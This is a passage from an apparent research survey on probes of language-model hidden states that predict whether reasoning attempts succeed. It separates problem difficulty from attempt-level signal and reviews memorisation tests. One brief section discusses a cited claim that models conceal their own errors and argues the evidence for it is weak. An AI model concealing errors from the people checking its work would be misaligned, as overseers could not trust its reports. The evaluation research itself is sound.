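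The score's within-problem AUROC is 0 because each attempt's score leaves out its own result. On the easy problem with 9 successes in 10 attempts, a correct attempt scores 0.89, since 8 of the other 9 succeeded, while the single incorrect attempt scores 1, since all 9 others succeeded. Leaving out a success always lowers the estimate and leaving out a failure always raises it, so the incorrect attempt gets the higher score in every same-problem pair. This comes from how the score is calculated, not from the model's behavior. The reference value for judging whether a probe carries information about the attempt is still 0.5.

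The same quirk makes the score understate how well difficulty can predict an attempt's result. In the two-problem example, it would rank all 18 same-problem pairs wrongly instead of tying them, and the pooled AUROC would be 0.81 instead of 0.90. The drop in AUROC is much smaller with many problems, but having few attempts per problem also makes the estimates noisy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed the score both with and without the attempt being scored, on customer-service tasks that agents had tried about four times each. The median AUROC was 0.855 without that attempt and 0.954 with it. The second figure is too high because each attempt's own result helps to predict it. The true limit probably lies between the two.

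### Rebuilding a published probe

When a dataset has many attempts per problem, a researcher can test the same probe both ways. Bulut did this with a close reconstruction of David's probe. He used a public set of 128 MATH problems, each with 256 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Bulut fed the recorded solutions back through the model and saved the hidden states of the last four tokens at ten points in the text, then trained the probe on some problems and tested it on others.

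After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then tested the same probe within problems. Only 22 of the 128 problems could be used for this, because the model nearly always solved the others. Those 22 accounted for 94% of all the failures. Their average AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), with more weight given to problems with more failures, as Bulut had decided in advance. Weighting by the number of pairs, as in the formula, gives 0.515. Both averages are consistent with chance.

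| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

This is the most direct evidence that an early probe of this kind detects the problem rather than the attempt. Difficulty could also more than account for the pooled score. On the same attempts, the pass rate of the other 255 solutions reached an AUROC of 0.981, so the probe had picked up only part of what difficulty could predict.

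The upper end of the interval limits the average within-problem signal, but not the signal on any single problem. A probe trained across problems could also miss differences between attempts at the same problem, because it can succeed without learning them. Bulut looked for these differences directly and found a small signal, mostly in a few problems that the model rarely failed.

The pooled score falls until it is indistinguishable from chance by token 16. All the solutions were still running at token 128, so the fall cannot be due to short solutions dropping out of the sample, which is how David explained a much later decline. Bulut concludes that the first few hidden states still contain information from the question, which disappears as the model writes.

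That may not hold more widely. David's score stayed around 0.8 until about the hundredth token, so the reconstruction matches the original at token 4 but differs from it soon afterwards. Afzal and colleagues' probes on olympiad problems were also as accurate at the end of a solution as before the first token. The amount of training data may explain the difference. David had 1,500 problems, and the reconstruction's 128 may be too few for a probe to learn how difficulty appears in later hidden states, where the text varies more. Another possible reason is David's limit of 512 tokens. A solution that ran past the limit usually had no answer yet and presumably counted as wrong, so David's correctness labels partly reflected solution length. In Bulut's data the solutions could run to about 32,000 tokens. Neither difference undermines the result at token 4, where the two pooled scores agree and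 only the within-problem test can distinguish the explanations.

There are other reasons for caution. To save memory, Bulut ran the model with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, although the full-precision model had written the solutions. The rounded model's most likely next token matched the recorded text about 91% of the time. Rounding adds noise, which could hide a small difference between attempts even though it left the large differences between problems intact. The reconstruction also covers only mathematics and a single model with 7 billion parameters.

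It also does not cover probes placed where a model has just stated an intermediate answer, such as those of Zhang and colleagues. Bulut predicts that these probes' scores would also shrink substantially with a question-only baseline and a within-problem test, but did not run either on them.

### When there is only one attempt per problem

Many datasets have only one attempt at each problem, which makes a within-problem test impossible. The alternative is to build the best possible baseline from the question alone, then add the information from the attempt and see whether the prediction improves.

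Bulut pre-registered this test, fixing the method and the criterion for success before looking at the results. The attempts came from two small open-weight models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on MATH problems of medium difficulty. The baseline predictor used the identity of the answering model, the problem's topic, its MATH difficulty level and five simple statistics of its text, such as its length and how many numbers it contained. The fuller predictor also used fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as the uncertainty of each next-token prediction and how much the model's hidden state changed from one token to the next. Bulut held back 17 problems for a single final test.

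The baseline's AUROC was 0.83 and the fuller predictor's was 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.054 to 0.167). The interval includes zero, so the test did not find an effect. On a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the early signals made the prediction worse by 0.09.

The early signals could still be useful despite this result. At the top of the interval, the fuller predictor would have a nearly perfect AUROC of about 0.99. To rule out a worthwhile effect, a researcher would have to specify in advance the smallest gain that matters, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below it. Bulut set no such margin and says that the result does not demonstrate equivalence.

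The test also had only 33 attempts. About half were by Gemma-4, and the baseline was already perfect on these, so there was no room for improvement. For Ministral-3, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but with 17 attempts that could easily be chance. Removing the human difficulty level from the baseline raised its score from 0.83 to 0.91, which suggests these figures are unstable. The predictor also used summaries of the hidden states rather than the states themselves, so it might have missed something that a probe would find. The reconstruction is much stronger evidence than this test.

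### How strong the baseline has to be

The value of such a test depends on the baseline. If the baseline measures difficulty badly, a probe can beat it just by measuring difficulty better.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a good example using factual questions instead of mathematics. Kazei trained probes on hidden states at the end of the question and compared them with four predictors that used only features of the prompt. The simplest predictor used word counts. The most detailed also used the question's subject and whether the question's author expected it to be hard. On 784 questions, for Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correctness beat the best of these predictors by 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. It won by 3.0 points on questions about events before the model's training data ended, but lost by 2.5 points on the obscure questions among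 them. Scores varied by three to six points between splits of the data, so none of these margins clearly differs from zero.

Probes on another model, Llama 3.2 3B, beat the best prompt baseline by 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA, two other sets of factual questions. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4 and 10 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the margin for Qwen3-4B on PopQA was only 6 points. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it would get wrong. The finding of a gain of 3 points or less is therefore specific to one small model and one set of questions.

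Kazei took the hidden states before the model had written anything, so the large margins for Llama are still not evidence about the attempt. The probe probably detects whether this particular model already has the answer.

For a probe used during the reasoning, a much better baseline is the same kind of probe applied at the end of the question. Bulut acknowledges that this would have been a stronger baseline than the text features in the pre-registered test. It needs no new attempts, since the same runs provide the hidden states. Afzal and colleagues' results can be read as this kind of comparison. Where their probe's accuracy rose during the solution, as on multiple-choice algebra, the gain could come from an answer emerging in the text or from the model representing the problem more clearly after working on it.

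Some researchers instead sort problems into groups of similar difficulty and test the probe within each group. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) did this with the five difficulty levels in MATH. A probe beat a language-model judge at every level for all three models tested, by 0.02 to 0.19, so the probe's advantage does not come only from easy problems. But the levels are human ratings, so they control for difficulty only partly, as do David's easy and hard halves.

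*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used a measure closer to what models find hard, which was how many of three other models had solved the problem, and compared only attempts at problems with the same count. A model's stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks, and the paper's own estimate of confidence scored 0.79. This is the best evidence here that confidence reflects more than difficulty. But four possible counts make a coarse measure, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that models differ in what they find hard. A model may nearly always fail a question that the other three all solved, and its confidence could reflect that. Comparing attempts at the same question would rule out this explanation.

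### Checking the layer before any computation

A quick test on embeddings can sometimes show that a probe relies on surface features. An embedding is the fixed list of numbers a model assigns to each token before its first layer, when it has done no computation on the problem. A probe that scores well on embeddings can't be detecting the progress of the reasoning.

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, caught a problem this way while studying DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They were looking for a hidden-state direction that showed when the model had found its answer. They first averaged the hidden states of answer tokens from correct solutions and subtracted the average for incorrect ones. This direction had an AUROC of 0.955, which would be among the best in this literature, but they rejected it because it already had that score at layer 0, the embeddings, and stayed at about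 0.95 through all 28 layers.

The paper attributes the score to properties of the problem text. But at the embedding layer, a token's vector depends only on the token, so the direction may instead reflect which answers tend to be right. For example, if problems with small whole-number answers are easier, the answer's digits alone would predict success.

The direction they kept comes from comparing early and late positions within the same correct solution, before and after the model settles on the right answer, so the problem is the same on both sides. Its AUROC was 0.573 at layer 0 and 0.758 at layer 18, so most of the signal appeared only as the model processed the text. This direction separates late positions from early ones rather than right answers from wrong ones, so the difference between its scores and the other direction's means little, but how each changes with depth is informative.

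A high probe score at layer 0 is good evidence of a surface feature, but a low score does little to rule out problem difficulty. Hidden states can reflect difficulty only after the model has processed the question, so a signal that comes entirely from difficulty may also grow from layer to layer. For probes at the end of the prompt, the layer-0 score is usually uninformative, because the last token is the same marker for every question and its embedding can't distinguish one question from another.

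### Uses for a signal about difficulty

A probe that detects only difficulty can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes at the end of each question to send easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many solutions to sample for each question before taking a majority vote. They stopped once the model had been confident in the first 1,000 tokens of 32 solutions, or once they had sampled 256 solutions in total. Compared with always sampling 256, this used 82% fewer tokens, and average accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.4%. Certainty that early in a solution barely predicts which of several solutions to the same question is right, but choosing how many to sample doesn't require that prediction.

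Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared choosing which tasks to attempt with stopping attempts that look likely to fail. They replayed recorded attempts at programming tasks under a fixed token budget. For one agent, they ranked the 500 tasks by how often another model had solved them, relative to the number of tokens each task used. With 2 million tokens, working down this list solved about 167 tasks. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53, and a policy that knew the agent's true success rates solved 173. The policies that accounted for token use had an advantage over any real system, because they knew each task's average token use from the full record.

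For the second agent, they tried stopping attempts early based on the output of a monitor that read the first five steps. This solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, than allocating the budget by difficulty. Using both together was no better than allocation alone. In simulations of better monitors, stopping early began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

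Choosing the best of several solutions to one question also depends on differences between attempts. The decomposition shows that a difficulty signal can't be used for this, because a score based on difficulty is the same for every solution to the same question. Bulut nevertheless lists this selection among the signal's uses.

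## What remains when the question is held fixed

To choose the best of several solutions to one question, a probe has to detect something that differs between the solutions. Researchers test for such a signal by sampling several attempts at each question, keeping the questions with both right and wrong attempts, and comparing the probe's scores only among attempts at the same question. Some signal often remains, but it is much weaker than scores pooled across questions suggest. In the most thorough study, it mostly tracks how soon an attempt will state its answer.

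### What the design removes and what it leaves

Two attempts at the same question share its topic, difficulty and familiarity, so none of these can directly explain a difference between them. Familiarity can still contribute indirectly, because a model might recall a stored answer in one attempt and work it out in another.

Attempts at the same question can also differ in ways that correlate with success but don't reflect the quality of the reasoning. One may be longer, use different words, state its answer sooner, or hit the token limit before it finishes. A probe can use any of these differences to predict success.

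The design also discards most of the data when a model is usually right. If a model solves a question 90% of the time, four attempts will include both a success and a failure only 34% of the time. At a pass rate of 99%, this falls to 4%. The remaining questions are ones the model sometimes fails, so the results may not apply to questions it nearly always solves. The pairs also overlap, since one attempt can appear in several of them, so researchers compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

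### When the labels are wrong

Kirin ran the most detailed same-question test, and the November 2026 version of the paper includes an audit of its earlier labels. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The main task is a synthetic logic puzzle. Each question lists some facts and if-then rules, and the model must decide whether they make a statement true, make it false or leave it open. Kirin sampled four attempts per question, with a limit of 448 tokens.

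Earlier versions of the paper cut each attempt just before its final-answer line and described the probe as predicting strictly before the answer. The audit found that 56% of 1,557 attempts already contained the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could have been checking a written answer instead of forecasting one. Other cuts came too early, because the model often wrote an empty answer line before it began to reason.

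The GSM8K data had a different fault. Kirin had cut off each attempt where the correct number first appeared, to keep that number out of the probe's input. Attempts that never contained it continued to their final-answer line, so where the text ended depended on the label the probe had to predict.

The token limit also caused some right answers to be marked wrong. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of attempts on 600 GSM8K problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the attempts that gave a readable answer were correct. In all, the original procedure marked 747 of 2,400 attempts as wrong when the model's answer was right. A probe trained on such labels learns partly to predict which solutions will be long.

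Excluding unfinished attempts, as Kirin did on the logic task, avoids this error but removes the slowest attempts from the comparison. About 30% of the attempts in the largest logic experiment had no usable final answer. In an earlier logic experiment, a probe on the hidden states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.71, which attempts would give no readable answer. If a study counts such attempts as failures, the probe's ability to predict them will count toward its score.

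### Reading the first 48 tokens

For a cleaner test, Kirin generated 599 new logic questions and gave the probe only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each attempt. Kirin excluded attempts that had stated an answer by then. Kirin chose the 48-token cutoff without looking at the correctness labels. It was the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training attempts had not stated an answer.

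Across questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, reached 0.515. But the lengths of the question's proof and prompt reached 0.686 on their own.

Kirin then ran a second experiment on 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. This time the baseline could include six facts about the question, such as proof length and the number of rules. The table shows how much the hidden states added to each baseline.

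| Baseline | Baseline AUROC | AUROC with hidden states added | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

The gain fell from 0.153 to 0.053 once the baseline included features of the question. The smaller gain is uncertain. It depends slightly on how the software divides questions into groups for cross-validation, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 arbitrary divisions. The question features also include the correct option, which a deployed monitor would not have. Kirin added the correct option because the hidden states contain information about it.

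The last row uses a stronger control, the model's hidden state before it starts writing. The first 48 tokens still added about 0.05, so they seem to contain a little information that was not available at the end of the question.

The same-question test gave a clearer result. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, which came from 43 questions (95% interval 64% to 83%). Token confidence and the question features did so in 52%. Kirin also scored all 237 available pairs, each with a probe that had not been trained on that question, and the correct attempt scored higher in 71%. On the first set of questions, it scored higher in 68% of 209 pairs. This is good evidence that, on this task, the hidden states differ between attempts that will succeed and attempts that will fail. The gain in the pooled comparison could still be small, because same-question pairs have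 little weight in it.

### The wrong attempts answer early

In 78% of the 237 pairs, the final answer appeared earlier in the wrong attempt than in the right one. Always choosing the attempt with the later answer would therefore do better than the probe, but this is possible only after the first answer has appeared.

The probe ordered 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong attempt was quicker, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs, in which the wrong attempt took longer. With so few pairs, a modest signal could have been missed in the second group, but there is no sign that the probe recognised slow attempts that would fail. Kirin suggests that in the pairs where the probe works, the model may be reaching a wrong answer too quickly. The timing analysis came after the main results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

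A further check makes it less likely that the probe was detecting a particular wrong answer as it formed. Kirin trained a probe to predict which option an attempt would choose and applied it to 155 attempts that turned out wrong. This probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the attempt gave only 17% of the time. About 88% of the attempts in this data were right, so a probe trained to predict the chosen option will mostly learn to predict the correct option from information about the question. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the right answer while writing a wrong one. When two attempts at the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each attempt to its own option only 54% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

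### What the visible text already contains

Two classifiers given only the text did about as well as the probe on the second set of questions. One, based on counts of words and letter sequences, ordered 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly. The other, a language model called DeBERTa that Kirin fine-tuned, ordered 72% correctly. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ordered only 62% correctly, so the result depends on the classifier. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa by about 10 percentage points on all the pairs, but DeBERTa did slightly better on the held-out ones.

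Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that the question and the tokens written so far fully determine a model's hidden states. The only randomness is in how the model picks each next token. Apart from small numerical errors, two attempts at the same question can therefore have different hidden states only if their text differs. So anything a same-question probe detects must be in the visible text in some form, though it may be much easier to extract from the hidden states.

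This weakens the argument in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models conceal their errors. Yuan and colleagues based that argument partly on the fact that a word-count classifier did worse than their probe. When the question is held fixed, such a gap can only mean that the classifier failed to extract something from the text.

### One task and one model

Kirin's result has not carried over to other settings so far. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe, given the first 96 tokens, scored the right attempt above the wrong one in 53% of 253 same-problem pairs (95% interval 45% to 61%). The interval includes both chance (50%) and a moderate effect, so the test is inconclusive. Answer timing also barely separated right from wrong attempts (AUROC 0.53). This is consistent with the probe depending on timing, but also with it having too few errors to learn from, since the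 model was right about 95% of the time.

A second version of the model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, gave 57% on the logic questions (46% to 67%), which is also unresolved. More than half of its attempts ended without a final answer. In most of the attempts Kirin read, the model was still adding invented options to the question's list during the 32 tokens the probe covered, so there was little reasoning to detect.

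### Tests after the reasoning is written

Yuan and colleagues ran their same-problem comparison at the end of the full solution. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared the probe's average error scores for wrong and right attempts. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means that wrong attempts got higher error scores on average, as they should.

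| Model | Problems with both right and wrong attempts | d |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 |

These results come from the paper's table, except the last row, which is the figure the paper reports separately for the distilled reasoning model. One sentence in the paper gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match its table. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.55 to 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.69. The same kind of probe scored 0.95 across problems with Qwen2.5-3B, so most of that score probably came from differences between problems. The value for Qwen2.5-14B is too small to distinguish from zero with 18 problems.

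In the distilled reasoning model, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected and was not statistically significant (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of usable problems. That may be right, but Qwen2.5-7B had one fewer problem and still showed a d of 0.63. The samples are all too small to show whether reasoning models differ from ordinary ones.

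As Bulut notes, this comparison used probes on complete solutions, so it does not support the claim that the model detects its errors from the first step. A complete solution already contains the answer and any mistakes that led to it. Even on complete solutions, the probe helped little in choosing between attempts. When it was used to pick one of 12 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, the pick was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, it did slightly worse than a random pick.

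A larger test on factual questions found a similar signal. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, sampled ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions from four datasets and probed the last token before the answer, after the reasoning was complete. The probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. It was lower than the pooled score on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.24. Counting how many of the model's attempts gave the same answer worked at least as well as the probe.

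Xi and colleagues also used the probe's scores to train a model to state its confidence. Giving every attempt at a question the question's average score, instead of its own, reduced the average calibration error on new datasets from 0.113 to 0.099. For this purpose, the differences between attempts at the same question seem to have been mostly noise.

Token certainty is also most informative near the end of an attempt. Zhou and colleagues got the best within-problem results for four of five reasoning models by averaging certainty over the final answer's tokens alone. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty averaged over the whole response performed close to chance within problems. They also found that certainty is higher for digits, symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words. An attempt written mostly in formulas can therefore get a higher average than one written in prose, whether or not it is right.

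### A few problems with a strong early signal

Bulut's reconstructed probe performed at chance when the problem was held fixed. After the main analysis, Bulut trained two other kinds of probe on the same 22 problems to check whether the first had missed something.

For the first, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, leaving only differences between attempts, and tested the probe on problems it had not seen. Its average within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and peaked at 0.556 after 32 tokens. So a small signal carries over from one problem to another, but it takes a few dozen tokens to appear.

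The null result after four tokens is partly unavoidable, because two attempts that open with the same four tokens have identical hidden states and no probe can distinguish them. This can't explain the weak results at later positions, where the texts have had hundreds of tokens to diverge.

For the second kind, Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem. After four tokens, three of the 22 problems had a strong signal, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. The model rarely failed any of these three, and they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The problems it usually failed showed no signal.

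In two of the three problems, the right attempts were four to six times as long as the wrong ones. In one problem, the median length was 2,364 characters for wrong attempts and 15,321 for right ones. In the other, it was 1,299 for wrong attempts and 5,168 for right ones. Bulut describes these failures as answers given without reasoning, recognisable from the first tokens.

In the third problem, right and wrong attempts were about equally long, and Bulut regards the early difference between them as a genuine difference in content. The evidence is thinner than for the other two problems, because this one had 17 failures and an AUROC of 0.78, while the best-scoring problem reached up to 0.76 by chance when Bulut shuffled the labels. The probe trained on other problems scored 0.93 and 0.86 on the two problems with short failures, but only 0.33 on this one. It apparently transferred between problems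 by detecting the opening of a hasty answer.

Bulut found that failed attempts were short, and Kirin found that wrong answers came early. Although they used different models and tasks, both results associate failure with stopping sooner. This association can reverse when a study counts unfinished attempts as failures, as Kirin did in the first GSM8K labels.

### Finding the step where an attempt fails

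If a probe followed the reasoning, it should predict the outcome, and its output should also change when an attempt goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly all with four attempts.

Their main probe, applied at the end of the reasoning, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. They then subtracted the part of its score that they could predict from the attempt's length, the problem's difficulty rating and source, and the answer's length and format. The AUROC fell to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger. These figures probably still partly reflect problem difficulty, since they controlled for it using a published rating and not the model's own pass rate.

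A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of checking and backtracking, scored 0.78 and 0.77 without these controls. The probe's lead of about 0.035 was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states with extra information.

To find out how each wrong attempt failed, they cut it off at many points and had the model continue from each one, usually 8 or 16 times. If almost no continuation succeeded from some step onwards, they treated that step as the point of failure. The table shows how often the probe missed a wrong attempt, meaning it gave the attempt at least a 50% chance of being right.

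| What the continuations showed | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed by the probe, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model almost never succeeded, even from the start | 72% | 80% |
| It could succeed until a particular step, then almost never | 71% | 81% |
| It could still succeed at every point tested | 49% | 47% |

The middle row covers failed attempts that were viable until something went wrong, which a monitor of reasoning should be best at catching. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed four in five of them. The main probe gave these attempts higher scores than the attempts in the last row, while a second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, tended to give them lower scores. Which failures a probe catches may therefore depend as much on its training as on what the hidden states contain.

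Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the point of failure in completed attempts by the smaller model. They compared it with a rule that uses only the attempt's length and picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. The rule works fairly well because failures typically come about 70% of the way through. It came within two steps of the failure in 46.9% of 2,289 attempts, compared with 46.3% for the probe. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a lead of 2.6 percentage points with one version of the training, but no clear lead with the other.

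The hidden states may still contain the information. The researchers estimated each point of failure from a small number of continuations, so the labels are noisy. Because of an indexing fault, the probes often used hidden states from slightly too early in the text, and for about half of the attempts the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The grader also marked some correct answers as wrong, but correcting these errors changed the results very little.

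### Whether the model is monitoring itself

A signal that survives the same-question test shows that right and wrong attempts already differ at the point where the probe reads them, but not that the model has judged how its reasoning is going. Suppose the model happens to begin an attempt by rushing to a conclusion. The hidden state encodes that opening, as it would any text. If hasty attempts at this task are often wrong, a probe trained on their outcomes will learn to give them low scores. The probe learns the link between haste and error from the researcher's labels, so the model need not have made that link itself. A person who read enough of these attempts could learn to make the same prediction.

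Kirin makes a similar distinction. The paper calls the signal "operational proto-introspection", which covers only what a probe can extract from outside the model. It follows the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey in reserving "introspection" for a model's access to its own states, which these experiments do not test.

Better evidence of monitoring would come from comparing attempts at the same question that also match in length and answering time. The probe would also have to work on tasks where wrong attempts aren't the faster ones. Kirin's 52 pairs in which the wrong attempt took longer come closest to this test, and they show no clear signal.

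The weak results do not rule out monitoring either. A model is perhaps most likely to check its work just after it reaches an intermediate answer, which is where Zhang and colleagues placed their probes. None of these same-question tests covers that position.

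## Changing the question and withholding the reasoning

Researchers test whether a model has seen a question before by changing what it receives. Comparing two attempts at the same question can't show this, because the question is equally familiar both times. Instead, they cut off the end of the question, alter a number in it, or make the model answer with no room to reason. If the model still gives the right answer after a change that should have prevented it from working it out, it probably recalled the answer. These tests need only the model's outputs and sometimes their probabilities, whereas other methods look for familiarity in the hidden states.

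### Completing a question from its opening

A model that has memorised a question can often finish it from the opening words. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for this by giving each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a question and letting it continue freely. It measures how often the continuation matches the rest of the question word for word, and how often it contains the right answer. The partial question usually doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer.

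One item is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which stops before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question about divisors.

The table shows how many questions each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

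| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these cut-off questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, it answered only 2.0% correctly. A general ability to guess how mathematics questions end would have helped on the new questions too, so memorisation is by far the best explanation for the MATH-500 result. The effect does not appear on every public benchmark, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the questions in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

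The test's answer count checks only the final number, so a model can score by accident, as Llama did when it reached the correct answer to one AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning. The last few words of a question can also be easy to guess. With 80% of the text supplied, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B each completed 5% of the questions in LiveMathBench.

A more basic limit is that completing a question shows that the model remembers the question, but not necessarily its answer. The two MATH-500 rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 54.6% and 53.6%, are nearly equal. One would expect this if the model recovered the missing text and then solved the problem as usual, but also if it had stored both the question and its answer.

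The test can miss contamination as well. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of questions from its training data and sampled 16 continuations of each. At least one continuation contained the right answer for about 39% of the questions. Paraphrasing the questions first lowered the rate to between 18% and 19%. A model trained on reworded test questions could pass this kind of test.

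### Editing the question

Another approach gives the model a complete question but changes its content. If an edit changes the correct answer, a model that is computing should change its response, while one that is recalling a memorized answer should still give the old one. A paraphrase doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that is computing should still get it right.

Two benchmarks from 2024 established this line of work. GSM1k is a set of new questions built to resemble GSM8K, so a model that does much worse on it has probably memorised part of GSM8K. Leading models did only slightly worse, which the GSM1k paper interprets as a sign of generalisation. GSM-Symbolic is one of several benchmarks that change the numbers in existing questions to test whether a model's performance holds up. Both let the model write out its reasoning, which later work showed seriously limits their ability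 to detect recall.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applies both kinds of edit to school mathematics questions in 11 languages. The researchers tested three reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without written reasoning at least once in ten tries, because those answers could come from either recall or silent computation. They then changed one number in each question and counted how often the old answer still appeared in ten new tries.

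Without written reasoning, models gave the old answer to 27–32% of the English questions, depending on the model, and to up to 52% in other languages. With reasoning, the English figures fell to 16–25%. Even these lower figures overstate recall, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Models also had ten tries at each question, so one that was guessing had ten chances to give the old answer.

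The researchers conclude that the models mostly recompute. The result suggests that recall accounts for a minority of these answers, but it is weaker evidence of computation than it seems, because when a model doesn't give the old answer, the count doesn't separate wrong answers from newly computed right ones.

The models answered 70–86% of paraphrased English questions correctly without reasoning, again within ten tries. Some of the failures would probably have occurred with the original wording too, because the researchers had selected questions the model had answered correctly at least once. They interpreted the high scores as evidence against recall of surface patterns. But a model can store the link between a question's meaning and its answer, and Lan and colleagues found that recall often survives rewording. Paraphrasing therefore tests whether the model depends on the exact wording,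 but a correct answer doesn't rule out recall.

### Redefining the arithmetic

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, changed the rules of arithmetic in GSM8K problems without changing the questions. For each problem, a script gave the four operators new meanings, which the prompt stated. For example, addition might become a + b − 2. If Karl has 30 cards and Ryan has 20 more, the answer for Ryan is then 48 instead of 50. The order of the steps stays the same, but any memorised answer is now wrong.

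Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write its solution as a computational graph, a list of operations that a program can execute, and then to state an answer separately. Executing the graphs gave the right answer under the new rules 44.3% of the time. The stated answers matched the new answer key 0.2% of the time and the original GSM8K key 42.0%. They conclude that the model built a correct graph and then gave a memorised answer.

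The experiment can't exclude another explanation. A model that ignored the new rules and did ordinary arithmetic, which is a very strong default, would also produce the original answer, even if it had never seen the question. When the untrained model had only two worked examples to follow, its stated answers matched the new key 21.2% of the time. Any stored answers were presumably already there before the training, so the training itself seems to have changed how the model produced its final line.

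Changing the numbers as well as the operators could separate habit from recall. The model would have no stored answer to the new question, so if it still gave the ordinary-arithmetic result, it would be acting from habit.

### Forcing an answer

Lan and colleagues combine new numbers with a ban on reasoning. Their method compares the original questions with twin questions, which have the same structure but different numbers and a different answer. It works as follows:

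1. Write the twins. A language model rewrites each question with a new story and new numbers of about the same size, keeping the solution method. It also writes the new solution and answer.
2. Check them. Two other language models verify the mathematics. If either objects, the first model tries again.
3. Force the answers. For an open-weight model, the researchers begin the response themselves with the words that introduce a final answer, so the model's next token has to belong to the answer. For a closed model, they instruct it to give the answer and nothing else.
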